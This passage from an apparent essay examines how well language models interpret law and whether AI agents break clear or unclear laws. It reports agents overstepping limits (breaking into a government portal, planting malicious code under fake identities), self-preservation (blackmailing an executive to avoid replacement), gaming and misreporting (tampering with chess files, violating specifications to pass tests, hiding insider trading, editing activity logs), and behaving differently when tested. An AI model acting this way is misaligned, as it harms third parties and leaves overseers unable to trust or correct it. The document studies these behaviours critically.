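Unanimity is a demanding test, though. If five models each departed from the usual answer 13% of the time, independently, they would fail to agree in about half of all conversations. Comparing pairs of models is fairer. When one of the five models differs from the rest, four of the ten pairs disagree, and when two differ from the other three, six do. So on the two worst rules, a randomly chosen pair of models would disagree at least 34% of the time. That is still a high rate compared with Fischman's minimum of 27% for disagreement between two New York asylum judges.

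However, no legislature enacted these rules, no court has interpreted them, and they contain none of the definitions found in a typical statute. Many of them also have nothing to do with the conversation at hand. For example, it is unclear how a recipe for soup could indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit. Turning comparisons into duties probably made the rules harder to apply, because people can often say which of two replies shows more concern for humanity without being able to say whether either shows enough. The experiment is good evidence that models read vague duties differently, but it probably overstates how much they would disagree about a traffic code.

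### Twelve ways of reading a rule

He and colleagues then tried to make the models agree more by telling them how to interpret the rules. They tested the five rules that had caused the most disagreement on 5,000 conversations. Each model judged every reply once with no instruction and once under each of twelve strategies drawn from law. The "narrow" strategy resembles textualism (interpreting a statute by its wording), and the "broad" one resembles purposivism (interpreting it by its purpose). The other ten come from traditional maxims for reading statutes, such as giving words their ordinary meaning.

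They measured disagreement by entropy. If a share p of the models answers yes, the entropy is:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

A 5–0 vote has an entropy of 0, a 4–1 vote 0.72 and a 3–2 vote 0.97. For all five rules, average entropy across the conversations was highest or close to highest when the models had no instruction. Many of the strategies increased agreement about a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few did so for the rule about humanity's benefit.

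The choice of rules exaggerates the improvement somewhat. He and colleagues picked these five because the models disagreed so much about them without an instruction. If any change to the prompt raises agreement on some rules and lowers it on others, rules that start with low agreement will tend to improve whatever the change is. A random selection of rules would have been a better test.

Agreement is also not accuracy. An instruction to answer yes every time would bring entropy down to zero. The strategies changed the content of the answers as well, since the narrow and broad instructions often reversed what a model had said without them. (Left to themselves, all five models leaned towards broad readings on average.)

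One result suggests that instructions of this kind have limited effect. The five models disagreed about the equality rule in more than 85% of conversations. But when one Qwen model applied the rule under the different interpretive strategies, its answers barely changed, and they were more stable than for any other rule. So the disagreement probably didn't arise because some models read the rule textually and others purposively. Some models may have treated a reply that never mentioned equality as a breach, while others did not.

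### Rewriting the rules

Legislatures can also amend a confusing statute. To try a similar approach, He and colleagues had a small model propose new wordings for five rules, while a larger one applied each wording under the twelve strategies. They kept the wordings that produced the least disagreement between strategies and tested them on the 5,000 conversations.

| Original duty of the reply | Revised duty | Entropy before | Entropy after |
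|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture and other cruelty | Not promote or condone it | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect privacy, property and similar rights | Not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, speech and religion | Contain nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimize overall threats to humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
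| Minimize long-term risks for humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce them | 0.337 | 0.016 |

Most of the seven people who compared the old and new wordings saw no substantial change in meaning, but that is hard to accept for the rule on torture. The revision replaced a duty to speak out against torture with a duty not to promote it. A soup recipe does nothing to discourage torture, so it is unclear whether it meets the original duty, but it clearly meets the new one. The revision removed the doubt by changing what the rule requires. The new rule may well be better, but a legislature that wanted the original could reasonably object. He et al. accept that their method does not guarantee that a revised rule still does what its author intended.

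### Rewording the question

In a test of the early model GPT-3, quoted in *Caveat Lector* (2024), Kolt found that performance depended heavily on how he worded a question about a contract, but was "altogether insensitive to the language of the contracts themselves". He suggested that this was because the question came at the end of the prompt, which may have an outsized influence on a model that works by predicting the next word.

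Later models were better at this, and some lawyers became optimistic about using them. Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman's *Generative Interpretation* (2023) recommends them, when there is little money for litigation, as a workable way to find out what the parties to a contract meant. Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, asked chatbots for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" in a dispute over whether a contractor's insurance covered the installation of an in-ground trampoline. He thought the models might reflect how ordinary people use words because their training data covers a very wide range of writing.

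Jonathan Choi reached a less favorable conclusion in *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025). He took five scenarios from Arbel and Hoffman's work and generated 2,000 paraphrases of each, where they had used 20. The answers varied considerably with the phrasing, and this held across different models and training methods.

Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, tested fewer wordings on many more scenarios. They asked GPT-4 and 14 other models about 138 insurance disputes, such as whether a GPS unit broken in a crash counts as a car "accessory", and worded the question nine ways for each dispute. One version asked whether the policyholder was covered, "yes or no", another said "no or yes", and a third asked whether the policyholder was *not* covered. Slight changes in wording could lead to very different conclusions, though none of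 them should affect who gets paid. The models' answers correlated at best moderately with those of 1,338 Americans who had judged the same disputes in an earlier survey.

People are also sensitive to wording, but the survey did not show them the nine versions, so we can't tell from the comparison how much more consistent they would have been. Either way, as Purushothama and colleagues warn, a party with an interest in the outcome could look for the phrasing that favours it. An AI agent could do the same when it checks whether an action is legal, and it might never reveal the phrasings it discarded.

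Language models sometimes give different answers to an identical question. Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme asked three models to decide invented legal disputes, with the randomness setting at its minimum. *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran 2026) reports that some models were inconsistent on as many as half of the questions. This problem is separate from sensitivity to wording, because a model that always says yes to one phrasing and no to another would still pass a test of repetition. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) reports that a model can become more consistent when a question is repeated while becoming less consistent when it is reworded.

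### A language model as judge

Those results all come from models that are now several generations old. Posner and Saran tested more recent ones on the car accident case that Klerman and Spamann had given to 61 federal judges. The plaintiff's pain, scarring and loss of enjoyment of life were worth $750,000. She could recover all of it under Nebraska law but only $250,000 under Kansas law, and the judge had to decide which state's law applied. Half the cases were set in Wyoming, where a rule selects the law of the place of the accident. The other half were set in South Dakota, where a standard selects the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. Klerman and Spamann took this to mean the state where both parties lived, and they arranged the facts so that the rule and the standard always pointed to different states.

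Posner and Saran ran OpenAI's GPT-5 through the eight versions of the case 25 times each, and repeated the experiment with seven other models:

| Decision-maker | Decisions that matched the answer key |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Federal judges | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

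GPT-4.1 applied the law of the shared home state every time, so it was always right in South Dakota and always wrong in Wyoming. Its answers were perfectly consistent, but its score was close to chance because it did not follow the rule in half of its cases.

The two perfect scores are impressive, and OpenAI and Google have released stronger models since. GPT-5 also kept its perfect score when Posner and Saran told it that it was in an experiment and when they asked it to consider sympathy for the parties. They tested only these two prompt changes, far fewer than Choi's 2,000. But the model had briefs from both sides and the full text of the authorities they cited, while the insurance questions came with a sentence or two of policy. The amount of legal material provided may matter as much as the choice of model. GPT-4o, one of the three models in Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's test, still matched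 the key 90% of the time here.

The answer key is open to doubt because, as Posner and Saran point out, the South Dakota authorities allow a court to depart from the law of the shared home state for a variety of reasons. One judge who did so dismissed the shared home as trivial, since the crash, the rental car and the hospital were all in Kansas. If this was a reasonable reading of the standard, the judge made no mistake, and GPT-5's 100 identical rulings in South Dakota show only that it consistently chooses one of two lawful answers.

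In an earlier study, *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o the war crimes appeal that Spamann and Klöhn had used with judges and law students. As with the students, GPT-4o's decisions tended to follow the precedent and were not affected by the defendant's character. Posner and Saran then asked it to predict how 25 federal judges would vote. It predicted that 18 would uphold the conviction in each of three versions of the case and that 17 would in the fourth.

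Real judges varied much more than that. When the precedent favoured conviction, they upheld the conviction 40% of the time if the defendant was sympathetic and every time if the defendant was unsympathetic, though only about eight judges decided each version. Current models may predict rulings better, but an agent that relied on GPT-4o would have missed the factor that most affected them, which was how sympathetic the defendant was.

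In another attempt, they told GPT-4o that real judges respond to sympathy and that it should too. Sympathy still did not affect its decisions, but they stopped depending on the precedent. Its written reasons still cited precedent 89% of the time, so someone who read only the reasons would have concluded that the precedent still mattered.

### Separating open law from model error

As with the asylum judges, disagreement between models may mean that the law is open or that one of them is wrong. Agreement is also harder to interpret with models, because they may share mistakes. If five models each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly and their mistakes are unrelated, all five will be wrong together about once in 3,000 questions. If they learned from the same texts and make the same mistakes, this rises to once in five. Real models fall somewhere between these extremes, and He and colleagues'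 panel included two pairs of models, each pair from the same developer.

Choi objected that running one model many times does not sample different judges, and Posner and Saran agree. They compare the practice to questioning one person repeatedly, and say they were measuring the model's average response.

To separate the explanations, we would need to put the same questions and materials to a large group of competent lawyers who could not confer. It would not be enough to ask them for a verdict. If 100 lawyers each found one reading slightly better, they would vote 100 to 0, even if all of them considered the other reading perfectly arguable. They would also have to say whether a competent colleague could defend the opposite answer. The results could then be read like this:

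| | Lawyers find only one answer arguable | Lawyers find both answers arguable |
|---|---|---|
| **Models agree** | The models are right, or they share a mistake if theirs is the other answer | The models share a preference for one reading |
| **Models disagree** | At least one model is wrong | The law is open, and the models may be reflecting that |

The lawyers would need enough time, because people make mistakes too. Wyoming's rule is about as plain as such rules get, but when the crash happened in Kansas and the plaintiff was the sympathetic party, only about a third of the judges in the experiment applied Kansas law. Posner and Saran suggest that some judges misread where the plaintiff lived and that others thought it unjust to limit her damages, neither of which would make the rule unclear.

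Nobody seems to have collected exactly this baseline. The insurance survey asked members of the public, so it can show what ordinary people understand by "accessory" but not which readings lawyers would accept. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) comes closer in one respect, since qualified Thai examiners and 26 models marked identical bar exam essays. But marking an essay about the law is a different task from deciding whether an action is legal.

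### One confident reading

When a statutory term has several legitimate interpretations, a language model often settles on one, bypassing the argument by which people would normally choose between them. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) call this "ambiguity collapse" in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*. One of their examples is an Iowa school district that had to comply with a law against library books depicting "sex acts". In 2023 the district used ChatGPT to screen its catalogue instead of having people review each book. It got a quick answer for every title, although librarians could have argued for years about what counts as depicting a sex act.

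People often settle ambiguities too, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues think models are different because so many people consult the same system, users tend to treat its polished answer as final, and there is usually no identifiable author and no way to appeal. They do not object every time a model chooses a reading, since it often has to choose one to be useful.

The main danger for a law-following agent is that it will not notice it has made a choice, and so will never apply its fallback rule for disputed actions. GPT-5's unanimity under the South Dakota standard is therefore more worrying than a 60–40 split would have been, since a split would at least have been a sign that the agent should be careful.

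Most of the experiments encourage this by allowing only two answers. People in the insurance survey could choose "can't decide", but the models had to say yes or no. The study by He and colleagues did ask for a confidence score from 0 to 100 with each verdict. But an agent needs to know whether the law is unsettled, and a confidence score is an imperfect measure of that. A lawyer can be certain that a question is open, and a model that reports 50% confidence may just be bad at law. Asking models directly whether the opposite reading is arguable would tell us more.

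### What a benchmark score leaves out

Developers usually measure a model's legal ability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with an answer key. LegalBench, one of the best known, has 162 tasks. By late 2025, according to Lawfare, GPT-5 scored almost 20 percentage points higher on it than GPT-3.5. On law school exams, GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B in 2022, and OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades in 2025. But speakers at the 2025 workshop on law-following AI gave several reasons why such scores may not predict how well an agent follows the law.

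Legal benchmarks may not resemble an agent's work. Exam questions supply the facts and make it clear that there is a legal issue, while an agent has to spot the issue while doing another task. Law also differs from place to place, so a good score on American questions is weak evidence about an agent working in Brazil. The legal documents that developers might learn from or test against can also be unreliable, since even briefs from the largest firms frequently contain errors.

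Answers also go out of date, as they would have in the Amazon case. Kansas limited damages for pain and suffering when Klerman and Spamann ran their experiment in 2017 and 2018, but the state's highest court struck down the limit in 2019. Posner and Saran avoided this problem by supplying the old law and checking that GPT-5 used it.

The answers may also have been in a model's training data. Posner and Saran tested for this by asking GPT-5 which study their materials came from. It failed to identify the study, and several times it confidently named the law professor Cass Sunstein. That is reassuring in this case, but few people who report a benchmark score can be as sure that the answers were not in the training data. Developers can also inflate a benchmark score by training a model on questions of the same style.

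The workshop's concern about subjective answers matters most for indeterminacy. Someone writing an answer key will be tempted to drop any question on which experts disagree, and a model could then score 100% without being tested on a disputed question. It would be better to keep those questions and give credit for the answer that both readings are arguable, after asking enough lawyers to confirm that they are. Keeping the questions but marking only one answer correct would be worse than dropping them, because it would penalize reasonable readings and train models to sound certain.

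## Whether AI agents break clear laws or exploit unclear ones

A model that answers every legal question correctly could still break the law when it works as an agent. It might do something every competent lawyer would call illegal, or it might rely on a doubtful reading of the law to do something lawyers would argue about. Clearer statutes and better interpretation would help only in the second case. In the best-documented incidents of 2026, the rules were mostly clear.

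### The Medicare portal

Early on June 19, 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending in Australia. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), it tried and failed to get non-public data from one government body, then broke into another's portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later told the government that the agent had made the server run its commands without an account or password, and that it had read parts of some internal files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

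In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologizes because its models accessed government websites "in ways they were not authorised to". Australia's Criminal Code makes it an offence to intentionally access restricted data, knowing that the access is unauthorized. A defence lawyer might argue that data is not restricted if anyone can reach it without a password. But the agent had to make the server do something its owner never meant to allow, and few lawyers would tell a client that this was legal.

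It is much less clear who, if anyone, committed an offence. The offence requires intent, and nothing suggests that anyone at OpenAI intended the breach. Kolt and colleagues point out that AI systems are not currently legal actors with duties of their own, and that concepts such as intent may not suit them. Australian law can find a company at fault if its corporate culture tolerated an offence, but a prosecutor would need evidence about how OpenAI was run. According to the law firm Sparke Helmore, organizations now have to think about how Australia's criminal and privacy laws apply to such incidents.

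A law-following agent that holds itself to the rules for humans doesn't need to answer that question before it acts. California's 2025 law on advanced AI models takes a similar approach, as Kolt and colleagues note, by referring to conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it. By that test, breaking into the portal was close to an easy case, even if no court ever convicts anyone.

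It is harder to establish whether the agent recognized that it was doing wrong. It had already met a limit on its access when it failed to get into one site, but a program can treat such a limit as a technical problem without classifying it as a legal one.

### Malicious code in a real project

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, asked agents to find protected data on a simulated network. It gave them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of them, agents took a total of 19 "unsanctioned" actions against real people and organizations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

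In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it. When someone challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

If a person had tried to plant malicious code on strangers' computers, lawyers would have little to argue about, since the attempt can be a crime even if it fails. It is less clear whether some of the other actions were illegal. "Unsanctioned" means outside the scope of the test, which is different from illegal, so the 19 actions should not be counted as 19 offences. GitHub, the platform that hosted the project, confirmed that some of the agents' actions violated its terms of service, but opening an account under a false name may violate those terms without being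 a crime.

The agent's instructions were less clear than the law. AISI had not specifically told it to leave real people alone, because earlier models had not seemed to need that instruction. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. This doesn't fully explain its conduct, since in other runs it had everything it needed and still went beyond the rules. An agent that treated illegal actions as unavailable would have had a reason to stop even without a specific instruction.

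Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated. A human defendant who honestly believed this might lack the intent that the crime requires. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the challenge in a simulation to test whether this belief explained the attacks. They found that the model's reasons for the belief were invalid, and that it often attacked even when it said, if asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. AISI (2026) also found that telling the model the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks.

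An honest mistake therefore explains only part of the behaviour. Mythos 5 got past a clear prohibition by adopting a convenient view of the facts, without relying on a doubtful reading of any statute. An agent that followed the strict reading of every disputed law could do the same, so these results also show a weakness in fallback rules for disputed law.

In four earlier incidents at Anthropic, Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during tests in which, according to Anthropic, people had told them that they were in a simulation without internet access. A misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The access may have been just as unauthorized as in the Medicare case, but the models had much better reason to think that nobody outside the test would be affected.

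### When the illegal route is easier

Experiments can show more about what prompts an agent to break the law, because researchers can vary the pressure on it while keeping the task the same. In 2023 Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn had GPT-4 manage a simulated stock portfolio for a struggling firm. A colleague tipped it off about an unannounced merger, and it had been told that management disapproved of insider trading. It traded on the tip in roughly three-quarters of runs and usually hid the real reason from its manager. It traded less often when the risk of getting caught was higher, which is how O'Keefe and colleagues' AI henchman would behave.

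In 2025, Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic tested 16 models as email agents at an invented company. Each agent learned that the executive planning to replace it was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. Instructions against such behavior made it less common but did not eliminate it.

Competent lawyers would not dispute that the blackmail was illegal, and the experimenters meant the insider trading to be equally clear. The rates are weak evidence of how agents behave in ordinary work, because the experimenters deliberately left them few other ways to succeed. The models tested are also old now, but newer ones are not always better behaved. AISI reported in September 2026 that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks on software projects more often than OpenAI's previous models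 did.

### Finding gaps in a rule

Other experiments test whether models notice and exploit ambiguity in instructions. In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025), Jio Choi, Mohit Bansal and Elias Stengel-Eskin gave models a goal and then an ambiguous instruction that conflicted with it. For example, a user might tell a model whose goal is to keep as much of its stock as possible to hand over "some". The model could hand over a single item and say that it had obeyed. The stronger models exploited such ambiguities, and those that did so reasoned explicitly about the ambiguity and the conflict between the goals, which suggests that they were not simply misunderstanding the user.

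In 2025, Alexander Bondarenko and colleagues told AI models to win against a powerful chess program. In more than a third of its games, OpenAI's o1-preview tried to tamper with the game's files instead of outplaying its opponent. The instruction to win did not explicitly require legal moves, but hardly anyone would read it as permission to tamper with the files.

Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini came closer to separating unclear rules from disobedience in *ImpossibleBench* (2025). They gave models programming tasks whose written specification contradicted the automatic tests, so a model could pass the tests only by violating the specification. GPT-5 did so 76% of the time on one set of tasks. On an easier set, its rate fell from well over 80% to about 1% when the instructions plainly told it to stop and report the conflict.

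That is good evidence that clearer rules can sometimes prevent most violations. But in the blackmail experiment, some agents broke an explicit prohibition. The stakes, models and tasks also differed, so we can't tell how much of the difference in violations is due to clarity.

None of these experiments on gaps used real statutes, and finding a gap in a user's request is easier than finding one in a tax code that lawyers have searched for loopholes for decades. A better test would give agents the same task under three versions of a law, one that clearly forbids a profitable action, one that clearly permits it, and one on which lawyers disagree. Agents would be exploiting unclear law if they took the action under the disputed version but not under the clear prohibition. If they took it under both, the law's lack of clarity would not explain their behavior.

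### A disputed exemption for research

The incidents have also produced a dispute about the law, but it concerns the developers' duties. The EU's AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development on an AI model before the model goes on the market, though this exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions". In October 2026 The Next Web reported that the European Commission had asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models, and that some lawyers thought the research exemption covered the companies' tests.

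The lawyers have a reasonable argument. The Act defines real-world testing as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, partly to check that it meets the Act's requirements, so a developer whose agent gets out by accident is not doing real-world testing. But an agent attacking a real website is arguably no longer in a laboratory, whatever its developer intended. The Act's preamble also says that developers of the most powerful general-purpose models should manage risks throughout a model's life. The answer may depend on whether the developer was already selling the model when it ran the test, since the exemption covers only the period before sales begin.

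If both readings are reasonable, this is a hard case about what the Act requires of Anthropic and OpenAI. Under either reading, though, an agent clearly could not treat its developer's exemption as permission to break into a website, because the exemption requires researchers to comply with other applicable EU law.

### Agents that only appear to comply

An agent might also obey the law only when it expects someone to check. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, calls this "performative compliance". She accepts that the law could impose duties on AI agents without making them legal persons, and points to Spanish investment funds, which are not legal persons but can be sued and fined in their own name. But she doubts whether developers can make an agent comply reliably. She cites the blackmail experiment and research in which models recognized that they were being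 evaluated and changed their behaviour to pass.

The blackmail experiment directly supports her concern. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in about 55% of runs where it said the situation was real, and in under 7% of runs where it said it was in a test. Mythos 5 seems to have done the opposite, using its belief that it was in a simulation to justify attacking. Suspecting a test may therefore make a model behave better or worse, so a low rate of illegal conduct in a simulation is weak evidence of how the model will behave outside one. Newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5 in AISI's replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested.

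Hernandez Delgado proposes monitoring agents after release, training that makes lawful conduct part of a model's self-image, and a benchmark to detect agents whose compliance depends on the context. Monitoring looks most useful, because an agent that can recognize a test can probably recognize the benchmark too.

She also argues that law does not avoid the problem of choosing values. An agent that follows the letter of the law will look for the nearest strategy that the wording does not prohibit. An agent that follows its spirit must work out the purpose behind each rule, which she thinks brings back the moral disagreement that law was supposed to avoid. This objection is serious where wording and purpose conflict, but it has much less force for blackmail or planting malicious code, which both the letter and the spirit of the law forbid.

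### What the incidents leave out

Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs, a figure that Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also gives. This 21% rate shouldn't be taken as the model's general rate, because the task was unusually hard, safeguards were off, and the runs were not independent. One agent left public instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and followed them.

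Incidents also become known only if someone looks for them and then discloses them. Information Age reports that OpenAI had documented the Medicare breach by August 12, after a review of billions of runs, but did not email the agency responsible until September 10. OpenAI's agents also hijacked a German wiki, and Fortune (2026) reports that the company confirmed this only after Reuters published the story.

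Selection affects the comparison between clear and unclear law even more. Breaking into a government portal can set off an alarm, whereas an agent that relies on a generous reading of a website's terms appears to be doing its job. Suppose that agents commit 100 clear breaches and exploit unclear rules 2,000 times, and that people notice one in ten of the clear breaches but only one in a thousand of the other cases. The public record would then contain ten clear breaches and two doubtful cases, although the doubtful cases were 20 times as common. The known incidents therefore show that agents sometimes break clear laws, but we cannot infer from them whether agents mostly favour disputed actions that bring large rewards, as we would expect from the earlier example of the research agent.
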